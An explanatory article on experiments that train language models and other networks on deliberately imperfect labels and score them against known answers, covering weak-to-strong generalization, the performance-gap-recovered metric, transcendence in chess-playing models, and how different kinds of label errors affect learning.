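# Training AI on imperfect data and scoring it against the truth

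## What is this kind of experiment, and why run it?

Most machine-learning systems learn from people. Someone writes answers, labels pictures or picks the better of two replies, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its output matches what that person supplied or preferred. This works well as long as the people are more reliable than the system. The results are also easy to check, since anyone who can supply correct answers for training can set some aside to test the system.

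On harder tasks neither of these things holds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer cannot reliably say whether the program does what the user asked or is safe to run. The reviewer's verdicts will therefore contain mistakes, and a system trained on them may learn those mistakes. Nobody can find out how many it has learned, because people who cannot label a task reliably cannot write its answer key either. If the system did come to judge code better than its reviewers, it would disagree with them where they were wrong, and those disagreements would look to them like the system's errors.

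One kind of experiment gets around this problem by using questions whose answers the researchers already know. They hide or corrupt those answers, train a system on what is left, and then score it against the correct answers. The system learns as it would from an overstretched human teacher, but the researchers can check the results. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) explains that the bad teaching usually has to be simulated, because when people really are unreliable at a task, that unreliability leaves researchers without a ground truth to score against.

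### The parts of the design

The experiment starts from a task with *ground truth*, meaning correct answers that researchers use for scoring and withhold from the learner's training. Ye and colleagues used mathematics problems, where a program compares the final number with the right one, and database queries, where a program runs the query and checks the result. Researchers can also invent the correct answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, gave fictional names to the entities in a realistically structured network of facts, so that no language model could already have been trained on those facts.

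*Corruption* is the process, natural or deliberate, that introduces errors into the answers. It produces the *seed data*, the imperfect answers, demonstrations or judgements on which the learner first trains. Abreu and colleagues corrupted their facts deliberately, swapping one entity for another of the same type (a person for a person, a country for a country) so that the false sentence read as plausibly as the true one. Burns and colleagues got most of their errors from a small language model. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and kept all its labels, including the wrong ones. The examples had to be new because a model can repeat memorised answers to questions from its training, which would make its labels more accurate than its real ability would produce.

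A *random error*, such as an annotator's slip of the finger, does not depend on the input, so repeated or similar examples tend to cancel it out. A *systematic error* recurs on recognisable inputs, so a learner can pick it up as if it were correct. For example, an annotator who believes that whales are fish will keep mislabelling whales, and collecting more labels from the same annotator will not correct the error.

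The learner in recent work is usually a language model that has had some training before the experiment begins. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages and books. In *supervised finetuning*, it trains further on a smaller set of questions paired with answers, which fits it to a particular task. The seed data are normally used in finetuning, so the learner may already have much of the ability in question before it trains on any wrong labels. Finetuning may then do little more than bring that ability out, which researchers call *elicitation*. When a more able model learns from the labels of a less able model or person, the learner is called the *strong student* and the labeller is called the *weak supervisor*.

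Researchers need two other scores to interpret the trained model's score. The lower one is the baseline, the quality of the seed data, which they measure by scoring the labels, or the supervisor who made them, against the ground truth. The upper one is the *strong ceiling*, the score of the same strong model after training on ground truth instead of the flawed labels. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task. That description is an intuition about what the score represents, and it fails in some cases discussed below.

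Finally, the learner is scored on a *held-out test*, a set of examples that played no part in the training, so that it gains nothing by memorising. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project in which AI agents at Anthropic searched for better ways to train a strong student. To keep training and testing separate, the researchers divided each dataset into one portion for training the weak supervisor, another for training the student, and two for testing, one similar to the training material and one different from it. They also deleted every training and test label from the workspace where the agents ran their experiments, to guard against *leakage*, which is any route by which ground truth influences the training or the choice of method.

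A higher score on a clean held-out test shows that the model's capability changed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that this does not show that the training signal stayed faithful to what people wanted. A model can score well on the test after learning from a reward that would lead it astray on other material.

### The usual score

Raw accuracy hides how much room there was for improvement, so Burns and colleagues put the baseline, the student and the ceiling into a single ratio, the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

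PGR = (student score − supervisor score) ÷ (ceiling score − supervisor score)

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. A PGR above 0 means the student scores higher than the weak supervisor that labelled its training data, which is called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

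A PGR is hard to interpret without the three scores behind it, because it depends heavily on the supervisor's score and the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example were 90%, the student's 75% would give a PGR of 0.5. If the supervisor scored 78% and the ceiling were 80%, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

Another problem is that PGR measures gains from the supervisor's score, although the student may have scored well above the supervisor before finetuning. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead measure gains from the student's score before finetuning. Their teacher, a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A seven-billion-parameter student scored 65.1% with no finetuning, 69.3% after finetuning on a random selection of the teacher's labels,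 and 73.8% after finetuning on the same number of correct labels. By their measure, the teacher's labels recovered 48% of the available gain. On the same scores, PGR is 0.85, and it would be 0.72 for the student with no finetuning.

Recovery can also exceed 100%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on weak labels filtered by a small network that estimates whether each label is right. One student scored 50.5%, against 49.6% for the same model trained on ground truth, a recovery of 114%. Most such differences were within chance, but in one of eight teacher-student pairings, the student trained on filtered labels scored significantly higher than the one trained on correct labels. The "ceiling" is only the score that one training recipe reaches with one set of correct answers, so another recipe can exceed it.

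The ceiling can also be too high for a fair comparison when the test comes from a different field than the training data, because a model may fall short there even if all its training labels were correct. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates the effect of changing fields from the effect of weak labels for reward models, which learn to predict which of two replies people prefer. On average across unfamiliar test fields, a strong model trained on correct labels from the original field scored 5.22 points below one trained on correct labels from the test field. Plain training on weak labels lowered the score by another 1.15 points. More than four fifths of the gap to the ceiling was therefore unrelated to the supervisor's weakness, but someone looking at a single ratio would have attributed the whole gap to the labels.

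### Three things "exceeding the data" can mean

The claim that a model has surpassed its training data can mean at least three different things. The easiest to achieve is beating the average accuracy of the labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in 101 were right, since some random labels are right by luck, and pure guessing would give about 10. Their best network still scored 91% on a test set with clean labels. But average accuracy is a low bar, because the worst labellers drag it down. If three annotators score 50%, 60% and 90%, their average is about 67%, so a model that scores 75% beats the average but is still less accurate than the third annotator.

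Beating the best single contributor is harder. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named and defined this achievement in *Transcendence*. Transcendence occurs when a model trained by imitation has a higher expected reward than any of its contributors over a fixed collection of test inputs, where the reward measures how good an answer is. Because the definition compares averages over the whole test, a transcendent model need not do best on every input. To borrow an example from Abreu and colleagues, a model that has learned from a cryptographer and a lawyer can outscore both across a mixed set of questions without outdoing either in their own subject.

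The distinction between the average and the best contributor applies only when several contributors supply the data. In the basic weak-to-strong design, one supervisor provides all the labels, so the two are the same.

This kind of experiment does not show the third achievement, which is beating every human. It can show that a learner beat the average of its labels and, where the researchers can score each contributor separately, that it beat the best of them. But the contributors are weak by design. If a chess model outplays everyone in a file of amateur games, that shows only that it is better than those amateurs. To show more, the researchers would have to include the strongest humans among the contributors or arrange a separate match against them. Either is possible only where something other than human opinion settles who is right, and the tasks that prompted this research, such as judging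 the million lines of code, have no such standard. Researchers are therefore arguing by analogy when they go from results on a weak model's student to a system that surpasses all its human teachers.

### The main variants

The design has several versions, which differ mostly in where the errors come from and in what stands for the truth.

| Variant | Source of the errors | Source of the truth | Example |
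|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped at random | A random process that the researchers control | The original, curated labels | Rolnick and colleagues |
| A weaker model as teacher | The small model's own mistakes | The dataset's correct answers | Burns and colleagues |
| Players capped by rating | Blunders of human players below a chosen strength | Results of games against a chess engine | Zhang and colleagues |
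| People under time pressure | Haste and misunderstanding | A more capable model's verdict against reference answers | Ye and colleagues |
| A simulated reward | A proxy reward model's imperfect copy of another model's scores | The scores of that other model, true by definition | Gao, Schulman and Hilton, discussed below |

The time-pressure version comes closest to the human case, but its standard of truth is less firm. Ye and colleagues asked online workers to answer 1,000 general instructions and allowed one to two minutes for each. The workers made mistakes that a random process would be unlikely to produce. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a statistical method built from many decision trees), described a natural forest that does not exist. Because open-ended writing has no single correct answer, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored the trained model's replies by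 comparing them with reference answers. The "ground truth" in that experiment is therefore another model's opinion, though presumably a good one.

A simulated reward goes further by treating a model's scores as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a system trains hard against an imperfect reward model. Measuring that with people would have taken a very large number of human comparisons, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the *gold reward model*, as the source of true scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. Since the gold model could score any reply at almost no cost, they could track both the true reward and the proxy's estimate throughout training. That comparison doesn't depend on whether the gold model's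 scores agree with what people want, but such agreement matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply the numbers to people.

### From noisy labels to alignment

The practice of adding errors to good data to see how they affect what a model learns predates concern about superhuman systems. It comes from research on noisy labels, which was motivated by the expense of careful annotation. Labels from web searches or casual workers are cheap but often wrong. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) lists the usual causes of wrong labels, including blurred images, expert mistakes, disagreement between experts, and accidental clicks. It also describes what had become the standard experiment, in which researchers take a curated collection such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, assume that all its labels are correct, add artificial errors,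 and compare the results with those on the clean version.

The simplest artificial error changes a label to any other class with equal probability. Cordeiro and Carneiro say this is unlikely to represent a realistic case but is still the field's main baseline. A closer imitation of real mistakes changes labels to similar classes, such as truck to automobile or bird to aeroplane. Both kinds of error were an inconvenience, since someone with more time or a bigger budget could have supplied the right label.

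In research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, the flawed labels stand for the best that people can do. According to Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, most earlier studies had either approached the problem of superhuman systems through theory and toy examples or looked at people supervising the models of the day, which they could still do fairly well. Proposals such as iterated amplification, in which a system helps to train its own successor, and sandwiching, which places a model between less and more expert humans, had already addressed this problem. Burns and colleagues supplied a version that anyone could run with two models and a dataset. It needs no human participants, so results come quickly. It works for any pair of models, so a researcher can gradually widen the gap between supervisor and student and see what happens. Any method that succeeds is also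 immediately useful, because weak supervision is cheaper than strong supervision even when both are available.

The type of error changed along with the purpose. A small model makes mistakes on particular kinds of question, for reasons specific to that model, and Burns and colleagues expected these mistakes to be much harder to overcome than randomly flipped labels. Most of their tasks were classification tasks, where the learner picks from a few fixed answers. Ye and colleagues extended the design to written solutions, program code and human annotators.

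By 2026, this kind of experiment was routine enough for AI agents to run. In a project by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of human preferences between chat replies, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, reached 0.97 in five days on the same dataset. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods on a full-sized Anthropic model with the company's own training system, but the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

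## How can a learner do better than the data it copies?

A learner that copies flawed answers can become more accurate than those answers because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If fifty people add up a long column of figures and most of them make a mistake, the correct total may still be the most common one, because the mistakes lead to many different totals. A learner that gives the most common answer will then be right, even though most of the people it learned from were wrong.

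### Counting the labels

Suppose researchers take pictures in ten classes and replace 80% of the labels with a class drawn at random from all ten. The true class then has 28% of the labels, made up of the 20% that were left alone and the 8% that were replaced but happened to draw the true class again. Each of the nine other classes has 8%. A learner that picks the most frequent label can therefore be right about every picture, even though only 28% of its labels are correct.

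This works only if there are enough labels to count. With one label per picture, the most frequent label is that label, so the learner is right 28% of the time. With ten independent labels per picture, it is right about 57% of the time, because any of the nine wrong classes can get more labels than the true class by chance. With a hundred, the true class gets about 28 labels and each wrong class about 8, so the learner is right more than 99% of the time.

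The learner needs more labels when the labels are noisier. If the researchers replace 98% of the labels, the true class keeps 11.8% and each other class gets 9.8%. The true class still leads, but detecting that lead reliably takes several thousand labels per picture. As a rule of thumb, halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed.

Rolnick and colleagues measured how fast this requirement grows by diluting correctly labelled digits with randomly labelled ones. With ten random labels for every clean one, their network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, in a training set of 22,000 examples. With fifty, it needed about 10,000 clean labels, in a training set of 510,000. Across noise levels, the number of clean labels needed rose slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean labels, which is close to the proportional rise the rule of thumb predicts.

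Most real datasets have only one label per picture, so the network has to pool labels across pictures that it treats as similar. A thousand photographs of trucks then act as a thousand votes on what such a photograph shows. This helps only if the pictures belong to the same class and the wrong labels are spread across different classes. The network doesn't count votes explicitly. Each label slightly changes its parameters during training, and Rolnick and colleagues explain that the changes from random labels roughly cancel, which leaves a small but consistent effect from the correct ones.

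A large network can also memorise each picture's label, in which case the errors in the labels don't cancel out. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes tests on small photographs in which up to 80% of the labels were random. Ordinary training tended to fit the noise in its later stages. Whether errors cancel out therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

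Doing better than the data also depends on the true label staying the most common one. If a wrong label becomes more common, for example because of a systematic error, extra data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

### Why plain imitation stops at the average

Imitation does not pick the most common answer by default. Zhang and colleagues study when an imitator can outscore its best contributor. They assume there are *k* experts, where an expert is any source that gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. Each question in the training data is answered by one expert, and every expert is equally likely to be chosen. They also assume that the learner has unlimited data and can fit any pattern in it.

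The usual training objective, called cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving a low probability to the answer that appears in the data. The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the learner ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities. If R stands for the average reward on the test questions, transcendence means that

R(learner) > the largest of R(expert 1), …, R(expert *k*)

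Proposition 1 in the paper is that a learner that samples from its learned probabilities can never satisfy this. Sampling from the average is the same as picking an expert at random for each question and giving that expert's answer. The learner's score is therefore

R(learner) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert *k*)] ÷ *k*

and an average cannot exceed its largest member. In the example with ten classes, such a learner would name the true class 28% of the time, exactly as often as its data did.

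A language model can adjust its probabilities before choosing an answer, however. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours likely answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the most likely answer becomes more likely, and close to 0 the model gives it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it also concentrates the probability on the most likely answer as the temperature falls to 0.

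Proposition 2 is that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always giving the most likely answer would beat the best expert. Propositions 3 and 4 describe cases where it would. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random. The ten-class example is such a case, because the expert is right 28% of the time but its most likely answer is always right. The learner doesn't need a crowd of experts here, because it only has to remove one expert's inconsistency.

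Proposition 4 concerns several experts, each perfect on its own share of the questions and guessing on the rest. Suppose there are three of them, each with a third of the questions, and every question has four options. Each expert scores 100% on its own third and 25% on the other two thirds, which makes 50% overall. On any question, one expert gives the right answer with certainty and the other two give it a quarter of the time, so its average probability is 50%. Each of the three wrong options gets about 17%. The learner's score then depends on the temperature:

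| Temperature | Chance of the right answer | Chance of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The learner gets everything right without being told which expert to trust on which question, because the specialist votes consistently while the other experts' guesses spread evenly over the options.

Both parts of that explanation can fail. The right answer leads each wrong one by only 1/*k*, so with a hundred experts the right answer would have a probability of 25.75% and each wrong one 24.75%. A real dataset might be too small to reveal that difference. The explanation also assumes that experts guess when a question is outside their specialty. If there were three experts and the two non-specialists always gave the same wrong answer, that answer would get two thirds of the votes. Each expert would then score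 33%, and a learner that always gives the likeliest answer would score zero.

Combining experts can also correct mistakes that making each expert more consistent would not. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who make opposite mistakes. Each gives the right answer 40% of the time and its own favourite wrong answer 60% of the time. If each expert always gave its most likely answer, both would always be wrong. Averaging them gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 30%, so a combined model that always picks the most likely answer is always right.

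Zhang and colleagues connect this principle to earlier work on combining the predictions of several models, where a majority vote often beats the individual models. They add that a single network trained only to imitate can have the effect of such a vote without anyone designing it to.

Always choosing the most likely answer is still not best for every question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) cites research on language models that found low temperatures best for some questions and more varied sampling best for others. This is consistent with Proposition 2, which is about the average over a whole test. If the most likely answer to a question is wrong, a model at temperature zero gives that answer every time, while a higher temperature leaves some chance of a right answer.

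### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess because game results measure how well someone plays. From about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023, they built three training sets that excluded players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The ratings come from Glicko-2, a system that estimates skill from results. An average player is rated about 1500, and someone rated 500 above an opponent can expect to win about 95% of the points from their games.

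They trained a network with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormer, on each set. It read games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. It never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To play, it had to produce a legal move as text, and it lost the game after five failed attempts in a row.

Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. To rate these levels on the same scale as human players, the researchers first had Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, networks trained to imitate people. The three levels were rated about 1552, 1842 and 2142.

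At a temperature of 0.001, which makes play almost deterministic, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000, which is still far above its cap. These two models passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap at any temperature.

Maia 1, which inspired Zhang and colleagues, had already shown a sign of the same effect. It learned only from players rated between 1100 and 1200 but consistently plays at around 1500. Maia has a different kind of network, so the effect does not seem limited to ChessFormer.

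To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers then took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played against the weakest Stockfish level. They used Stockfish's evaluation function to estimate the chance of winning for every move, and compared the results with those for moves sampled at higher temperatures.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was among Stockfish's top five |
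|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The model's rating rose sharply even though its average gain was only about two percentage points. The gain was uneven, with large improvements in a few positions and little change in most, as one would expect if the model was avoiding blunders. A weak player may choose sensible moves for most of a game and then give away a queen. Other weak players usually see that particular danger, so the most common move in the position is safe. Because a single blunder can lose a game, avoiding a few can raise a player's rating a lot.

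### Why did the strongest data give no gain?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the explanation is diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, and a vote among many such players removes the mistakes. But players rated 1500 may share the same gaps in understanding, rather than resembling noisy players rated 2000, and a vote among them can't fill those gaps.

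To check this, the researchers used *entropy* to measure how much players' choices of move varied in the same position. Entropy is high when choices are spread evenly and low when nearly everyone picks the same move. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose, as it should if the hypothesis is right. The measurement covers only positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. These are mostly openings and endgames, so most of the middle game is left out.

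The rating cap and the diversity also changed together, so the chess results cannot show which of them mattered. A better test would hold the cap fixed and vary the diversity. Zhang and colleagues varied diversity in a much simpler simulation, where five artificial experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a slightly distorted version of the correct rule. The learner beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. This result supports the mechanism, but only in a setting built to resemble the theory.

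Network size and the lack of a board probably don't explain why all three models ended up near 1500, because a network of the same size played considerably better after different training. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess model that played 200 games against each of several older ones, with each side choosing the legal move it rated most likely. The ChessFormer capped at 1500 took 11% of the points, which puts it about 363 rating points behind the new model. Chess-GPT, which is the same size and also reads games as characters, took about 28%, which puts it about 166 rating points behind. The comparison doesn't separate the quality of the games from other differences in training, so it leaves the diversity explanation open.

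### How well does chess fit the theory?

The theory assumes that every expert could answer every question. In chess, almost every position after about move 15 is new, so there are no votes from other players to count. The model has to treat new positions as similar to ones it has seen. Zhang and colleagues found that its internal representations group positions by who is winning, which suggests that it can pool evidence across different games. This is only indirect evidence that the model does anything like voting in the middle game.

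The theory also compares scores on a fixed set of questions, but a chess player's moves determine which positions come next. People earned their ratings against other people, while the models' ratings depend on games against an engine and on the bots used to calibrate it. The uncertainty in the engine's ratings, roughly 45 to 60 points, is too small to explain a gain of several hundred points, but a systematic difference between human and engine opponents could shift all the models' ratings together.

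The researchers also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, improved the answers. But nobody scored the people whose writing had trained the models, so the test doesn't show whether the models did better than those people.

Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. If a good chess move wins the vote, then by definition many of the players would have chosen it themselves.

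### Choosing the right expert

An imitator can outperform the data it copies in ways other than cancelling errors. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Tom Cunningham (2023) derived five mechanisms from a formal model, starting with noise. Abreu and colleagues later divided transcendence into three kinds. *Skill denoising* cancels errors, *skill selection* follows whichever expert knows about the question, and *skill generalization* combines pieces of knowledge that no single expert has together. They tested all three by training language models on the fictional facts described earlier.

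The denoising experiment differs from Proposition 3 in that each simulated expert held fixed beliefs, some true and some false, and repeated the same falsehood whenever the subject came up. But different experts held different false beliefs, so errors that were systematic within one expert were random across the group. With 100 experts, each knowing only 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 were spread across different wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

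Voting fails when most people share a misconception. It can still work if those people seldom write about the subject. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the fields, each scores 60%. If each of them supplies half of the text on both subjects, a model that samples from what it learned also scores 60%. If each supplies 80% of the text in their own field, the model scores

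0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

The learner beats both experts without a lower temperature. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

Abreu and colleagues put the requirement for two experts, a and b, into a theorem. For the model to surpass both, the following quantity must be positive on average over the test questions:

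(a's reward − b's reward) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text)

A model that samples from a mixture of experts' writing can outperform the best expert only if the experts who know more about a question tend to write more about it. This condition isn't sufficient. If one expert is better at everything and also writes most of the text, the condition holds, but the model will still do worse than that expert.

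To test selection, the researchers sorted their facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert more knowledge of some clusters than of others. On average, an expert knew 1% of the facts in one version of the test and 10% in another. The researchers separately varied how closely experts kept to subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more closely to those subjects.

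This result is less surprising than it looks. At the strictest setting, an expert writes a fact with a probability equal to the expert's accuracy on that fact's cluster. If the expert knows some clusters completely and others not at all, everything it writes is true, and the model only has to memorise clean data. At looser settings the text contains more falsehoods, but Abreu and colleagues created them by random swaps, as in the denoising experiment. If the swaps differ from expert to expert, these falsehoods also scatter and cancel out. The experiment therefore shows that specialised writing helps, but it is a weaker test of whether selection can overcome a misconception that most people share.

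Recent work on groups of language models involves the same choice between counting votes and trusting specialists. These groups combine answers from finished models instead of learning by imitation, but the arithmetic is similar. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), the best single model, Google's Gemini, did better when it deliberated with copies of itself than a mixed group of models did. The paper's explanation is that a crowd cannot win when one member is consistently better and the members share biases. Another company's models did best on a different kind of task, and nobody could have known beforehand which would be best. Always following the best member avoids wasting its knowledge in an equal vote, but it requires some way to identify that member.

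*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) examines methods that learn how much weight to give each model in a group. Its analysis suggests that the weights exploit how the models' errors are related, so that one model's answers offset another's mistakes, rather than simply relying on the few best models. These relationships can be found only by looking at the models as a group. Learning the weights also requires some feedback about which models were right. A plain imitator gets no such feedback, so it has to rely on specialists writing more in their own fields.

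### Combining what no expert knows

In skill generalization, unlike the earlier cases, no contributor gave the right answer. Abreu and colleagues studied it with questions that require finding one fact and then using it to find another, such as where a company's founder was born. One expert knows who founded the company, another knows where that person was born, and neither can answer the whole question.

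A model might do better than the data it copies because combining facts is simpler than memorising every combination. If each entity has 20 kinds of relation, the model could store 20 single facts per entity and one general rule for chaining them, instead of up to 400 two-step answers per entity. If training favours simple solutions, the model may learn the rule from two-step questions that a single expert can answer, then apply it to questions that need facts from more than one expert.

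To isolate the ability to combine facts from different experts, the experiment used expert text with no errors. A language model with one billion parameters was trained on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, but scored 34% on two-step questions that required facts from different experts. Shortcuts based on which names tend to appear together would score 20%, so the model did combine some facts, but it failed on most of these questions even though it knew both facts involved.

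Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but each expert knows only a limited number of them. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step facts made no difference.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step helped most. When it named the founder before giving the birthplace, it scored above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since each step is now a question that some expert could answer. Reasoning in writing may therefore let a model surpass its sources by recalling one fact at a time, without needing a new ability at any step.

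The chess models and the models trained on fictional facts began with no information about their subjects, so they lacked the advantage that pretraining can give a strong student.

Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, where a model learns to do something that its sources could neither do nor easily assemble from what they knew. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues that this is possible because predicting what people write requires understanding the world they write about, and a learner may come to understand that world better than they do. Its example is Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets without finding the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to work out that planets move in ellipses. The analogy depends on what the records contain. Brahe recorded measurements,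 so his tables reflected the planets' actual positions, apart from small errors. A reviewer's verdict on a program too long to understand contains much less information about the program, and a learner that found the pattern behind many such verdicts might only have learned how the reviewer thinks.

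## Does it matter what kind of errors the data contain?

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can produce learners of very different accuracy, because only some errors cancel out. Researchers therefore classify label errors by what the errors depend on. The types, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a learner to overcome, are uniform flips, flips between particular classes, errors that depend on the individual input, and errors that follow a simple rule.

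### Errors that depend only on the class

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of photographs of cats, dogs and trucks. A *transition matrix*, T, gives the probability of each label for each true class:

T(i, j) = the probability that an example of class i carries the label j

Every row adds up to 1, and the entries on the diagonal, T(i, i), are the probabilities of a correct label. In uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every example has the same chance ε of a wrong label, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. With K classes,

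T(i, i) = 1 − ε, and T(i, j) = ε ÷ (K − 1) when j is not i

At an error rate of 40%, the matrix for the three classes is:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Dog | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Truck | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The true label remains the most common one as long as ε is below (K − 1) ÷ K, which is 50% for two classes, 67% for three and 90% for ten. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy at any error rate below this limit, even without special treatment of the noise.

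Flips between particular classes can do more damage at a lower rate. Suppose the annotators label 60% of the cats "dog" and make no other mistakes:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Dog | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Truck | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only a fifth of the labels are wrong, half as many as in the uniform example. But the most common label for a cat is now "dog", so a learner that picks the most common label gets every cat wrong and scores 67%, although 80% of its labels were correct. Adding more labels per cat makes the majority less accurate. A single label is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 about 25%, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

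The labels still contain enough information to identify the cats, because in this example only a cat can receive the label "cat". A learner that knew the matrix could work backwards from the labels using the relation

P(label j | picture) = the sum over all classes i of P(true class i | picture) × T(i, j)

Some training methods build this relation into the quantity they minimise. However, Cordeiro and Carneiro describe T as hard to estimate in practice. Some methods estimate it from a set of clean labels, which a real project may not have.

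Rolnick and colleagues tested how strongly the errors can favour one wrong class before a network fails. They trained networks on handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, and made one wrong label more common until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two labels were almost equally common. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong label was a digit that networks often confuse with the true one.

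### Errors that depend on the input

A single transition matrix gives every picture of a cat the same chance of being mislabeled. In practice, an annotator is more likely to mislabel a blurred picture than a clear one, so the probability of an error depends on the picture as well as the class. Researchers call this *instance-dependent noise*, and its transition matrix T(x) can vary with the input x.

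Two datasets can have the same average matrix and very different effects. Suppose 40% of the cats in each are labelled "dog". In one dataset, every cat has the same 40% chance of a wrong label. "Cat" is still the most common label for any kind of cat picture, so a learner with enough data can get all the cats right. In the other, the annotators mislabel every curled-up cat, which make up 40% of the total, and no others. A network that can recognise a curled-up cat will learn to call it a dog, and will be right about only 60% of the cats.

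Errors that follow a simple rule, as with the curled-up cats, are usually the hardest to overcome, because the learner can pick up the rule from a few examples and apply it to new ones. But an error that depends on the input isn't always learnable. If a label were wrong whenever one particular pixel's brightness was an odd number, the input would determine every error, but a network would probably treat those errors as random.

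Cordeiro and Carneiro also describe *open-set noise*, where the true class is not one of the available labels, as when a dataset of cats, dogs and trucks includes a photograph of a horse. This can be less harmful than mislabelling. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled pictures from a different collection, accuracy fell only about half as much as when they added mislabelled pictures from the same collection.

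### Do artificial errors behave like human ones?

Early experiments with uniform noise suggested that networks could tolerate almost any number of errors. In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues reported more than 85% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 when they trained a network with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, their network had the right class among its five best guesses more than 70% of the time when trained with five random labels per clean one. But in all these tests, the errors did not depend on what the picture showed.

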